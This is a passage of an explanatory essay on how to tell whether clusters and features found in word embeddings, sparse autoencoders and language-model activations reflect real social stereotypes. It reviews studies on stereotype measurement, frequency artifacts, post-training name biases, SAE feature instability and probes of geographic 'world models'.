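A cluster comes closest to the definition of a stereotype when the model extends the association to individuals for whom it is false. Static embeddings can't show this, because every Fiona has the same vector. A language model, however, can be told that a particular Fiona grew up in Leeds and has never been to Scotland. If it still gives her a Highland childhood, it is applying a generalisation against the evidence; otherwise, the association was only a default guess.

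The final criterion is whether people recognise the link as a stereotype. Crowd workers did well at matching words to clusters of names, but a correct match may show only that they know the association, as with "kosher" and Yael. *How Agents Represent Humans* (2026) includes a more direct check, in which people labelled 280 items for stereotypes. GPT-5.1's agreement with the human majority was 0.90 on whether an item asserted a stereotype, but 0.76 on what kind of stereotype it was. The 0.90 is less impressive than it looks because GPT-5.1 had initially judged only 50 of the items to be free of stereotypes, so a person who always answered "yes" would have agreed with it 82% of the time.

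Whether people recognize a cluster as a stereotype also depends on their background. A British reader may see a cliché in a list of four words that seem unrelated to a reader in Chengdu. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) measures stereotypes as an interaction between group and attribute. In a simple case, this means testing whether a model prefers "stingy" over "generous" more strongly for Scots than for Swedes. In many of the models, stereotypes about people from particular regions were weaker in Russian, Spanish and Chinese than in English. Across the 98 sets of stereotypes available in all four languages, language accounted for about 6% of the variation in the scores, and the type of stereotype for about 10%.

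By these criteria, the invented cluster is a cultural association. It would be a stereotype only if it included a trait word, or if the model did not use the information it was given about a particular Fiona.

### Do readers notice what the vectors measure?

Surveys provide some evidence that associations in vectors match what people believe. *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs About People?* (2020) found a close match on average across 17 dimensions of meaning. The match was much better for gender than for race, and reliable only for the most prominent biases. But surveys measure beliefs in society at large, not what a particular body of text conveys to its readers.

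In *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?*, Müller, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2025) tested the second question with an experiment. Their vectors came from nearly 700,000 German news articles, too many for anyone to read, so they built small sets of sentences about one group. They chose Italians because the articles portrayed that group in a fairly balanced way.

Each set linked Italians to an emotion only indirectly. In one pair of sentences, an Italian politician blames the government for an "escalation" and a mayor fears an "escalation" of violence. The shared word connects "Italian" with "fear", although neither sentence expresses fear of Italians. The researchers made three sets of 347 such pairs, one for fear, one for admiration and one neutral. They removed all other mentions of Italians from the articles, inserted one set, and trained new GloVe vectors. They repeated this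 100 times per set, because a word with so few mentions gets an unstable vector. The median scores were in the expected order, although those for admiration and the neutral set overlapped.

Then 1,937 people from a German-language survey panel each read 50 sentences from one set and rated the portrayal of Italians on seven-point scales. The set they read accounted for 20% of the variation in how positive or negative they found the portrayal, 21% in how much admiration they saw and 16% in how much fear. The researchers had planned for an effect of 2%. Contrary to one prediction, readers of the admiration set saw no less fear than readers of the neutral set.

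This agreement is substantial, but it covers only one group and three levels of one scale. Müller and colleagues point out that it doesn't show whether a particular difference in scores corresponds to a particular difference in what readers perceive. Their readers were also unusually well educated, and Italians living in Germany might have read the sentences differently.

The researchers couldn't find enough sentences linking Italians with fear, so they took sentences about Spaniards and changed the nationality. Readers still picked up the association, and it also appeared in the vectors. A score can therefore track the impression a text gives of a group even when that impression is partly artificial and matches no established stereotype, which limits what we can conclude about stereotypes from this experiment.

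### Group differences that people don't share

Models can also generalise about groups in ways that people do not. Zhao and colleagues showed four Rorschach inkblots and eight abstract artworks to people and to two models, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct. These images have no agreed meaning, so a model can't repeat a familiar link between an image and a group.

In one task, 300 people each looked at four of the images and, for each image, named three objects, three concepts and a feeling that came to mind. The models did the same after an instruction such as "You are a Republican". In the other task, people and models predicted how members of two opposed groups would answer, with 300 human participants for each of five pairs of groups.

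To measure how much the groups' answers differed, the researchers gave each set of words to a model and asked which group it came from. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The table shows the accuracy with GPT-4o mini as the judge, first for direct answers and then for predictions about the groups.

| Groups | People | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans / Democrats | 49.3 → 65.0 | 50.5 → 90.4 | 64.0 → 79.3 |
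| Women / men | 53.8 → 74.8 | 50.9 → 84.9 | 59.9 → 90.4 |
| Extroverts / introverts | 60.0 → 77.1 | 77.3 → 99.9 | 80.9 → 97.2 |
| City / country people | 50.8 → 74.9 | 55.6 → 95.4 | 72.9 → 95.0 |
| Morning / night people | 51.9 → 78.2 | 64.7 → 97.0 | 65.0 → 85.7 |

City people and country people saw much the same things in the images. Human participants expected the two groups to differ moderately, while both models predicted answers that were almost perfectly separable. The models' answers were also less varied than people's. When the researchers mapped the answers by meaning, human predictions stayed fairly close to the direct human answers, but the models' predictions often fell in a different region entirely. Zhao and colleagues call this "stereotype hallucination", to distinguish it from the ordinary exaggeration they found in people.

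The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Each model answered the same prompt 80 times, and repetitive answers are easy to classify. GPT-4o mini also judged its own answers. When Llama judged them instead, the accuracy for GPT-4o mini's predictions about women and men fell from 84.9% to 71.0%, compared with 63.8% for people's predictions. Both models are small and well behind those of late 2026, so the results may not hold for current systems.

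If these findings hold, they make it harder to use human recognition as a criterion. The models' portrayals of city and country people concern social groups and go far beyond any real difference, but they don't match what people believe. The survey's definition would exclude them because it requires a belief to be widely held. That would be a mistake for someone worried about how a model treats people, because a generalisation that only the model makes can still do harm, and nobody would think to look for it.

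### Regions without agreed borders

Even the facts about a place can be hard to state. "The Levant" and "the Bible Belt" have no official borders, and the second name is itself a generalisation about the people who live there. In *Geo-Alignment of Vague Cognitive Regions*, Karimi, Janowicz and colleagues use both as examples of regions that exist mainly in people's minds, and test four others: the Alps, Northern and Southern California, Kashmir and the Sahara.

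They divided each area into squares of 20 by 20 kilometres and gave the coordinates of each square's centre to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini-2.5-Flash. One prompt asked whether the point was inside the region, and another asked for a score from 0 to 1. The table shows how much the models' yes-or-no maps overlapped, measured by the Jaccard index.

| Region | GPT-4o and DeepSeek | GPT-4o and Gemini | DeepSeek and Gemini |
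|---|---|---|---|
| California (north/south) | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Alps | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Kashmir | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Sahara | 0.23 | not tested | not tested |

Karimi and colleagues attribute the pattern to uneven training text. English-language sources describe California and the Alps at length, while accounts of Kashmir come from rival political perspectives. All the prompts were in English, which may also have helped California. The regions are not strictly comparable because the Jaccard index tends to be higher when a region fills more of the map, and every point in California had to be north or south.

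These figures compare models with one another, not with people. A survey of people's idea of a region was available only for California. The researchers map its results next to the average of the models' scores, but they don't measure how closely the two agree.

This affects how we judge the Inverness cluster. Inverness is in the Highlands on any definition, but there is no fixed fact about whether a town near the edge of the region is, so we can't say that a model exaggerates the town's association with the Highlands. A model could also be quite wrong about where the Highlands are without stereotyping anyone. Its map would be relevant to stereotypes only if the model also inferred something about the people who live within the boundary it draws.

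### Agreement with people is not evidence of mechanism

If an association matches what people believe, that is a good reason to call it a stereotype, because human beliefs define stereotypes. But the match is not evidence of how a model computes its answers. A spreadsheet containing the average survey response for every word would match the survey perfectly just by looking up cells.

Caliskan and Lewis make a similar point about people. They hypothesize that people learn some stereotypes from the way words occur together, and they stress that this is a claim about which information people use, not how they use it. The mind could extract the same pattern as word2vec with a completely different method. They also note that people's biases almost certainly shape the text too, which would make the two match even if nobody learned a stereotype from word patterns.

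### Naming a cluster after seeing it

Analysts usually read a cluster's contents before naming it, which makes it easy to find a stereotype in almost any list. In a 2018 draft of their paper, Kozlowski and colleagues warned of the tendency to "creatively confirm expectations" when interpreting text.

An analyst who knows many stereotypes can easily find one in a random list of words. Suppose the analyst knows 40 stereotypes, about groups such as nationalities, religions and professions, and a random list has a 2% chance of seeming to fit each one. If the chances are independent, the probability that the list fits at least one is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%. With ten random lists, the analyst is almost certain to find at least one "stereotype".

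The invented cluster could plausibly be labeled "Highland tourism" or "settings for romance novels" instead of "Scottish". In a lowercase vocabulary, it could even be "first names", since Glen and Heather are both first names. Each label seems obvious once someone suggests it, and a reader who sees only the label and the four words has little reason to object.

The analyst should treat the cluster's label as a prediction and test it on words that weren't used to choose it. For example, "Susan" should be closer to the cluster's centre than "loch" if the cluster is about first names, but farther away if it is about the Highlands. If the cluster reflects a stereotype of Scots as miserly, "stingy" should be closer to Scottish names than to equally common Scandinavian ones. The analyst should write these predictions down before looking at the vectors.

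Another check is to ask people who haven't seen the analyst's labels to name a mixture of real clusters and random lists of similar words, without telling them which are which. If they find stereotypes in the random lists about as often as in the real clusters, the stereotypes are coming from the readers.

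## What besides social stereotypes can produce a cluster?

Beliefs about Scots may not have produced a cluster, even if readers who haven't seen the analyst's label agree that it looks Scottish. An unbalanced collection of text, word frequency, the later stages of a model's training, the geometry of the vector space, or the SAE that found the cluster can produce the same list of words. Researchers can test for each of these.

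### Uneven collections of text

Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, asked whether speakers of Polish, English and French attach the same emotions to words. They started from published ratings of how pleasant and how arousing people find thousands of words. For each language, they fitted a direction in a set of static embeddings along which the ratings rise. Earlier researchers had aligned the three sets so that translations lie close together, which makes the directions comparable. The Polish and English directions for pleasantness had a cosine similarity of about 0.88. Sikora and colleagues then subtracted one direction from the other and clustered the words closest to the difference.

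Some clusters could reflect cultural differences. Words about killing and illness were more strongly associated with arousal in Polish, and words about art and ornament in English. But other clusters were lists of names. The Polish vectors produced towns and regions around Kraków, Tarnów and Wrocław, the English ones produced the Appalachian rivers "allegheny", "shenandoah" and "kanawha", and the French ones produced Québécois surnames such as Tremblay and Gagnon. Someone who saw only one of these lists might mistake it for a cultural difference in emotion. Sikora and colleagues judged that these clusters came from the training text. A town like Tarnów has many associations in Polish text, but in English text it is a rare foreign word with no particular emotional tone.

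A tight cluster does not necessarily reflect a stereotype. The average cosine similarity between members was 0.45 for a cluster of Polish towns but 0.34 for a cluster around "talented" and "educated", which the researchers tentatively interpreted as cultural. An even tighter cluster, at 0.61, contained "unblocked", "indeffed" and "muzemike". "Indeffed" is slang among Wikipedia editors for an indefinite ban, and MuZemike is the username of a Wikipedia administrator. This cluster reflects the website that supplied the text rather than the attitudes of English speakers.

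Sikora and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis on balanced collections of text and with other methods of alignment. For the invented cluster of "Inverness", "Fiona", "glen" and "heather", a researcher could train new vectors on equal amounts of travel writing, news and fiction, then retrain them with one source left out at a time. If the cluster disappears without the travel writing, it came from that genre. Nobody can retrain a large commercial model this way, but if its training text is public, a researcher can at least count how many sources contain the four words together.

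### Rare names

Word frequency can create an association independently of what people write about a group. *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions* (Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022) describes an example in 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. Most areas had too few tweets to train good vectors separately, so the researchers trained word2vec on a mixed sample from all areas, then continued training a separate copy on 500,000 tweets from each area. They ran WEAT on each copy, using African American and European American names with pleasant and unpleasant words, and averaged the results of five repetitions.

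They compared the scores with five measures of racial attitudes and segregation in the same areas. The table shows the relation in standard deviations, first without controls and then with different controls. An asterisk marks a significant result.

| Controls | Implicit bias (IAT) | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
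| None | 0.23* | 0.23* | −0.19* | −0.23* | −0.19* |
| Standard | 0.22* | 0.14* | −0.10* | −0.18* | −0.12* |
| Black share of population | 0.12* | 0.16* | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Relative frequency of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

The relations in the first row are significant but have the wrong signs. Areas where white residents expressed more racial resentment had *less* biased tweets according to WEAT. Every relation remained significant after applying the standard controls, which include poverty, education and population density, but none did after controlling for how often Black names appeared relative to white ones.

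People use positive words more often than negative ones, and word vectors tend to separate common words from rare ones, so rare names end up closer to unpleasant words. Black names are rare in tweets from areas where few Black people live. These areas therefore got high bias scores regardless of what their residents wrote about Black people.

Van Loon and colleagues call the measured bias "a complete methodological artifact", which is a little stronger than their table supports. With 214 areas, a true relation of 0.10 could easily fail to reach significance, and the figure for segregation is the same under all three sets of controls. But the scores clearly add little to a count of names.

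A more direct check would be to delete random mentions of the more common names until both lists are equally frequent, retrain the vectors and run WEAT again. To check a cluster, a researcher can compare the cosines between its words with the cosines between random words of the same frequencies. If "Fiona" is no closer to "glen" than to other words about as rare as "glen", there is no Scottish association to explain.

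### Training after the text

In pre-training, a chatbot learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. Developers typically train it next on example answers, then on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better (preference data), and finally with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. These later stages use far less text, but they can create associations that rarely appear in ordinary writing.

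In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked each of four models for a story 5,000 times, with prompts as simple as "Write a story." The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo, whose developers publish its training data. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the 20,000 stories. Just over half of the stories mentioned a lighthouse, and about a quarter had a character called Elias.

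The table compares how often some of these words occur per million words in the stories, in 2,700 contemporary novels, and in the fiction that OLMo was trained on during and after pre-training.

| Word | Generated stories | Novels | Pre-training fiction | Later-training fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
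| baker | 161 | 20 | 10.6 | 11.9 |

The names seem to come from later training, where "Elias" is 13 times as frequent as in pre-training fiction. Within later training, at least one of the 11 words appeared in 3.0% of stories in the example answers, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning texts. These shares probably overstate how common lighthouse stories are, because the 11 words include "baker" and "mayor", which are more common in novels than in this data.

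Frequency alone can't explain the pattern, because even in the last training stage about nine in ten stories contain none of the words. Hamilton and Mimno found many stories about copyrighted characters or with adult content in the data used later in training. They speculate that the model learned to avoid such stories and wrote harmless ones about lighthouse keepers instead, but they did not test this. They could trace the words only in OLMo's training data, because the other three companies keep their data private.

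Invented names can recur together too. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked Claude, GPT and Gemini models to make up scientists and other experts. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the name Aris Thorne in 93% of answers about a single expert. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 for a pair, Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen appeared together in 23% of answers.

Brzozowski and Chung say that such pairs occur far more often than chance would predict, but the 23% (7 of 30 answers) is weak evidence for this. Elena Vasquez appeared in 18 answers and Marcus Chen in 9, so if the names were independent, they would appear together in 5.4 answers on average. A less prominent result, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more convincing. Marcus Chen appeared in only three answers and Elena Vasquez in six, but all three of his also included her. That would happen by chance about once in 200 times.

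The name Elena Vasquez fell from 66% of the single-expert answers in Claude Sonnet 4 to 6% in Sonnet 4.6, released less than a year later. Popular beliefs about scientists don't change that fast, so a stereotype about scientists' names is unlikely to explain the pair. Brzozowski and Chung think that Anthropic suppressed the names deliberately, although a change in the training data could have had the same effect.

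The names have since spread into text that future models may learn from. On Zenodo, a research repository run by CERN, Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records of papers from journals that don't exist, and Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author. A model trained on such pages could learn associations between these names from their co-occurrence, and an analyst who didn't know the names' origin might think the associations came from human culture.

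Both studies examined only what models write, not their activations. A model could write "Elias" and "lighthouse" in the same story because training made each more likely separately, without linking them directly. Researchers can find out when a link arose by giving the same inputs to versions of a model saved before and after each stage of training, then comparing the activations as well as the stories. If "Elias" and "lighthouse" become associated only after training on the preference data, the association did not come from pre-training text.

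### Definitions of points with no word

Some patterns appear in parts of a model's embedding space that contain no words. In the blog post *Mapping the semantic void* (2023), mwatkins picked random points in the embedding space of GPT-J, inserted each one in place of a word in the prompt "A typical definition of '…' is", and recorded how the model continued. GPT-J is an open model with 50,257 tokens, each represented at the input by a vector of 4,096 numbers.

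The definitions changed with distance from the centroid, the average of all token embeddings. Nearly all tokens lie at a distance of about 1. At the centroid, the definition was "a person who is not a member of a group". Near distance 1, most definitions were still about members of groups, with some about power or states of being. Further out, the definitions were about religious orders, royalty, holes, marshes, valleys and a great many small round objects. Beyond about 500, group membership was again the main theme.

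In the post, mwatkins tentatively called this a primitive "ontology", a basic scheme for organising concepts. One reader compared it with the way ethnographers map a culture's knowledge. If that were right, the model would organise concepts around who belongs to which group, and the many definitions about Jews, Mormons and the British royal family would be part of that scheme.

A follow-up post, *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* (2024), extended the experiment to 15 more models, including versions of GPT-2, Pythia and OpenLLaMA. Group membership was again the most common theme. Eight of the 16 models produced the same phrase for someone who doesn't belong to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (the Mormons). The replication shows that the result isn't specific to GPT-J, but the models don't provide independent evidence, because several were trained on the same or similar text.

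Readers of the first post soon explained part of the pattern. It had described the token embeddings as lying in thin shells, one around the centroid and another around the origin (the point where all the numbers are zero). Dmitry Vaintrob pointed out that random vectors do this too. If each of n coordinates varies independently around its mean with standard deviation s, then the distance from the centre is

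distance ≈ s√n, give or take about s/√2

With n coordinates, the spread is 1/√(2n) of the distance, or about 1% when n is 4,096. The spread for GPT-J's embeddings is larger, at about 8%, but the embeddings also form a shell around any other point. The post now includes a note accepting this.

Geometry doesn't explain where the centroid lies. GPT-J's 50,257 token vectors are each about 2 from the origin. If they pointed in random directions, their average would be less than 0.01 from the origin, but it is 1.72 away. Another commenter suggested that this reflects which words the vocabulary contains. If a language had 100 words for snow, their similar vectors would pull the average towards snow. On this account, the centroid is where the vocabulary is most crowded, and there is no reason to treat it as the centre of the model's concepts.

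The vague definitions at very small and very large distances may come from layer normalisation, which rescales the vector at each position before the next part of the network uses it. In a comment on *Mapping the semantic void II*, a reader described how this might work:

1. Attention adds a tag to the inserted vector, marking it as the thing to define.
2. Normalisation rescales the vector and the tag together.
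3. Attention in a later layer looks for the tag, in order to fetch the information needed for a definition.

If the tag has length 1 and is at right angles to the inserted vector, it makes up 1/√5, or about 45%, of the total length when that vector has length 2, but only 0.5% when the vector has length 200. At that size, the later layer doesn't identify anything to define, and the model gives a generic answer. A vector close to the centroid would lead to a similar answer because it has no particular meaning.

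The commenter had not tested this, but it fits one of the post's results quite well. When mwatkins moved the embedding for "broccoli" directly away from the centroid, the model still defined it as a vegetable at a distance of 145, and as a member of a group only beyond that. When mwatkins moved it towards the centroid, the model defined it as a member of the British royal family at about half its normal distance.

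mwatkins objected to this explanation because the same definitions appear when the prompt asks for the meaning of an empty pair of quotation marks, with no inserted vector. GPT-4's base model answered "a person who is not a member of the clergy". This shows that unusual vector lengths aren't necessary to produce these definitions. But it supports the broader idea that models give these answers when they have nothing to define, which is a much simpler explanation than a hidden ontology.

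The wording of the prompt also affects the definitions. With "According to the dictionary, '…' means", about 90% of the definitions closest to the centroid became "to be" or "to become". Farther from the centroid, the themes were much the same as before.

The references to Mormons may also come from how the text was generated. In most of these experiments, the model always or almost always chose its most probable next word. One commenter noted that this favours long phrases in which every word is predictable from the ones before, even if the whole phrase is rare. After "a member of the Church", few continuations are obvious. When mwatkins gave GPT-4's base model a definition ending with those words, it continued with "of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints" in over 30% of cases and with "of England" in nearly all the rest.

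A researcher who finds a theme in such a region should therefore ask the same question about the empty string, reword the prompt, and sample less probable words from the model. If the theme also appears for the empty string, it is not specific to that region.

### Features that depend on the tool

SAE training starts from random weights, and different starting weights can produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the starting weights. The runs shared only 30% of their features.

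In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 to see which features reappear across runs. They counted a feature as reappearing if another run had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. That average is much higher than 30%, but the SAEs were smaller and the model was different.

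The unstable features were mostly about the surface of the text. Their automatic labels mentioned substrings in 38.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for the stable features. Removing unstable features also harmed the model's predictions less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many because they were active less often.

The unstable features are not pure noise, because together they covered much the same region of the activation space in one run as in another. The SAEs divided that region differently in each run, so a feature for "Highland scenery" could be one of many possible ways to divide a region that the model does use.

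The remedy is to train a few more SAEs and look for the feature in each. Few features reappear at intermediate rates, so five extra runs are usually informative. A feature that reappears in 95% of runs has a 77% chance of appearing in all five, and one that reappears in 5% of runs has the same chance of appearing in none.

Méloux and colleagues' warning about networks with random weights also applies to automatic labels. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the randomized models. They had a language model label each feature based on texts that activate it. They then gave the language model texts with certain tokens marked and had it judge from the label whether the feature activates on those tokens.

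In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the labels scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained one. Scores dropped almost to chance in a control that gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred. A random network with fixed token vectors still responds consistently to "glen", so an SAE can find a feature for that word, and a label that says the feature responds to "glen" will be accurate.

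Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew in later layers, but in the random ones most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A feature that is active only on "glen" is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned anything. One that is active on "Fiona", "Inverness" and "heather" in quite different sentences is much better evidence, because nothing in a fully random network would lead it to group those words.

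In a follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. In one version they fixed the features' directions at random, in another they fixed what activates each feature, and in a third they let the directions move only a little from their random start. The restricted SAEs scored close to normal ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for label quality and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model's knowledge.

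The directions in the third version are only partly random. Each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so up to 36% of its squared length could be learned. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the learned part is enough to point a direction noticeably towards a real concept. Good scores for this version therefore don't show that the features of ordinary SAEs are meaningless.

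Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and many rare. Four types of SAE each accounted for 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common. An SAE is therefore most likely to miss a link between rare concepts, such as Scottish first names and moorland plants, or to merge it with something else.

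An automatic label is therefore a poor basis for calling a feature a stereotype. The labels do carry some information, since GPT-5 could predict from their wording alone whether a feature was stable, with 88% accuracy. But a feature that only detects the letters "glen" could be labeled "Scottish landscapes", because most of the texts that activate it would mention Scottish valleys. A researcher can test this with a few new sentences. If the feature activates on "Glendale, California" but not on "the hills above Loch Ness", it is detecting the spelling.

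## Does a readable pattern show more than word co-occurrence?

A cluster can pass all these tests and still reflect only which words appear near each other in text. Researchers can check whether a language model's activations contain more than this by looking for the same pattern in static embeddings, which record little besides co-occurrence. Place names make a good test case because the locations of cities are well established.

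### A map in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, represents where places are and when historical figures died. Their datasets included the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. They ran each name through the models, saved the activation at its last token, and trained linear probes on these activations to predict a place's latitude and longitude or a person's year of death. When they plotted the predictions for places not used to train the probes, the points formed a recognisable map.

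Gurnee and Tegmark took this as evidence that the models learn more than "an enormous collection of superficial statistics", and wrote that the models have the "basic ingredients of a world model". That term has no agreed definition, but *Beyond World Models* (2025) uses a common one, in which a world model tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. A map doesn't include such rules, and Gurnee and Tegmark said that what they found was not a causal model of the world. Later work has been less careful; *From Tokens to States* (2026), for example, cites their study as support for the view that language models develop internal world models.

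Gurnee and Tegmark knew of a simpler explanation. A model might have one feature for being in France, another for being in Peru, and so on. A probe could then multiply each feature by the average latitude of its country and add up the results. The map would look good, but its geometry would come from the labels used to train the probe.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. In the largest model, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 for places in the missing country, while guessing would give 0.5. The probes tended to get a missing country's relative position right but not its absolute position. The researchers called this weak evidence for a real map, because features for larger regions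 could produce the same result.

### The same places in static embeddings

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed a stricter condition, that a network has learned a world model only if an equally simple probe could not read that model directly from the data. They warned that co-occurrence statistics already contain a rough linear model of geography, and gave Gurnee and Tegmark's study as an example.

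Barenholtz tested this in *World Properties without World Models* with the same places and people, the same type of probe and the same division into training and test items. The only change was to replace the activations with static embeddings. For names with several words, such as "Lake of the Ozarks", the probe received the average of the word vectors.

Both studies score their probes with R-squared (R²), which compares a probe's errors with those of someone who always guesses the average:

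R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

If four towns lie at latitudes 0, 20, 40 and 60, their average latitude is 30, and the squared distances from that average add up to 2,000. A probe that predicts 10, 10, 50 and 50 is wrong by 10 each time, so its squared errors add up to 400 and its R² is 1 − 400/2,000 = 0.80. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does worse than guessing the average scores below 0.

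The average R² for latitude and longitude was 0.50 for GloVe, 0.56 for word2vec and 0.59 for fastText, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for the Llama-2 models. For the year of death, it was 0.42 to 0.57 for the static vectors and 0.79 to 0.84 for Llama-2. Some names make the task easier for every method, because about a quarter of the original place names came with a state or province. Gurnee and Tegmark moved this to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". An average of word vectors for that name includes the vector for "Iowa".

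Averaging can't distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, so Barenholtz also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which provides static vectors for Wikipedia entities as well as for words. The table compares the methods on the 5,984 test places that have an entity vector. The last column gives the median distance between the predicted and true locations.

| Representation | R², latitude | R², longitude | Correlation within countries, latitude | Median error |
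|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entities | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 758 km |

The entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B on R², but Pythia's typical error is only half as large. R² squares the errors, so a few names placed on the wrong continent can offset many precise predictions. Comparing only R² would therefore miss a substantial advantage of the language model.

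For historical figures, the entity vectors performed almost as well as Llama-2-7B, with an R² of 0.80 compared with 0.82 and a median error of 109 years compared with 84.

### Country, town and continent

The four towns in the example also show that a predictor can get a high R² with little geographic information. If the towns at 0 and 20 are in one country and those at 40 and 60 are in another, the predictions of 10 and 50 are the two countries' averages. They give an R² of 0.80 without any information about which town in each country is further north.

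Most real countries are small compared with the distances between them, so this shortcut works even better on the full dataset. A predictor that gives every place the average coordinates of its country reaches 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above the score of any of the language models. Co-occurrence also provides information about a place's country, because texts mention places in the same country alongside the same language, currency and institutions.

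Ordering places within a country is a harder test of whether a model has a map. GloVe almost completely fails it, and Llama-2-7B does only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.36 for latitude. When Barenholtz replaced each of the Llama-2 probe's predictions with the average prediction for the place's country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, so the differences the probe predicted within countries were making it less accurate overall.

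But the activations contain more local geography than this probe revealed. Barenholtz removed everything that a linear formula could predict from the country and trained a new probe on the remaining activations. Its R² was close to zero, which confirms that the original map mostly reflected countries. Yet its correlations within countries were 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, up from 0.35 and 0.23 with the original probe on the same places. Also removing what the static vectors could predict lowered the correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. Barenholtz concludes that the language model's advantage is smallest within countries, but these figures suggest that a probe trained on the whole world is a poor way to measure that advantage.

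Every method failed the most demanding test, which leaves an entire continent out of the training data. R² fell to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude with Llama-2-7B, and to −0.03 and −0.68 with the entity vectors. When the Americas were left out, Llama-2's median error there was about 152 degrees of longitude, more than a third of the way around the globe.

The probe's failure to generalise doesn't show that the model has no map. A probe trained without the Americas has to predict longitudes far outside its training range. The map may also be curved, as Karkada and colleagues found for geographic representations, and a linear formula that fits one part of a curved surface can be badly wrong about the rest.

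*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) also separates recall of known places from predictions about regions outside the training data. It compares the model's descriptions with those of the nearest known places to check that the model isn't just reusing them. However, the model receives coordinates through an added input, so the results don't establish what an ordinary language model learns from text.

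### Where the map comes from

Karkada and colleagues explain mathematically why co-occurrence can produce a map. Suppose the distance between two US states alone determines how often their names appear together, relative to how often each appears overall. The strongest patterns in the co-occurrence table then change slowly across the country, so neighbouring states get similar values. Word embeddings consist of these patterns, and a linear probe can combine a few of them into latitude and longitude. The proof assumes that places are evenly spaced, but the researchers found similar patterns for the 48 contiguous states in both word vectors and language models.

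The place names don't have to appear together. In a test with months, Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from their Wikipedia statistics. The resulting vectors still arranged the months in a circle in the right order, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". The researchers expect geography to work the same way.

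Barenholtz looked for words that could play this role for places. He measured how close each of 15,923 common words was to each of 33,500 place names in GloVe, then correlated the results with the places' latitude and longitude. The list included few country names or other obviously geographic terms.

- Eastern places were closer to British spellings, such as "learnt", "organising" and "centred".
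- Western places were closer to words for American universities and cities, such as "purdue" and "anaheim".
- Southern places were closer to "dengue", "madagascar" and "australians".
- Northern places were closer to a mixture that included "theorem" and "xerox", which Barenholtz does not try to interpret.

The strongest correlations were about 0.45, and words such as "dengue" and "learnt" stand out partly because they are the extremes of a very long list. They still show how indirect the clues can be. Dengue is a disease of warm regions, so its link with southern places reflects a fact about those places. The link between "learnt" and Delhi or Nairobi reflects only the variety of English in which people tend to write about those cities.

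Projecting out the directions for country names lowered the R² for predicting latitude from GloVe embeddings by about 0.10, compared with 0.03 for similar sets of random words. Most of the signal remained, so it is spread over many kinds of words.

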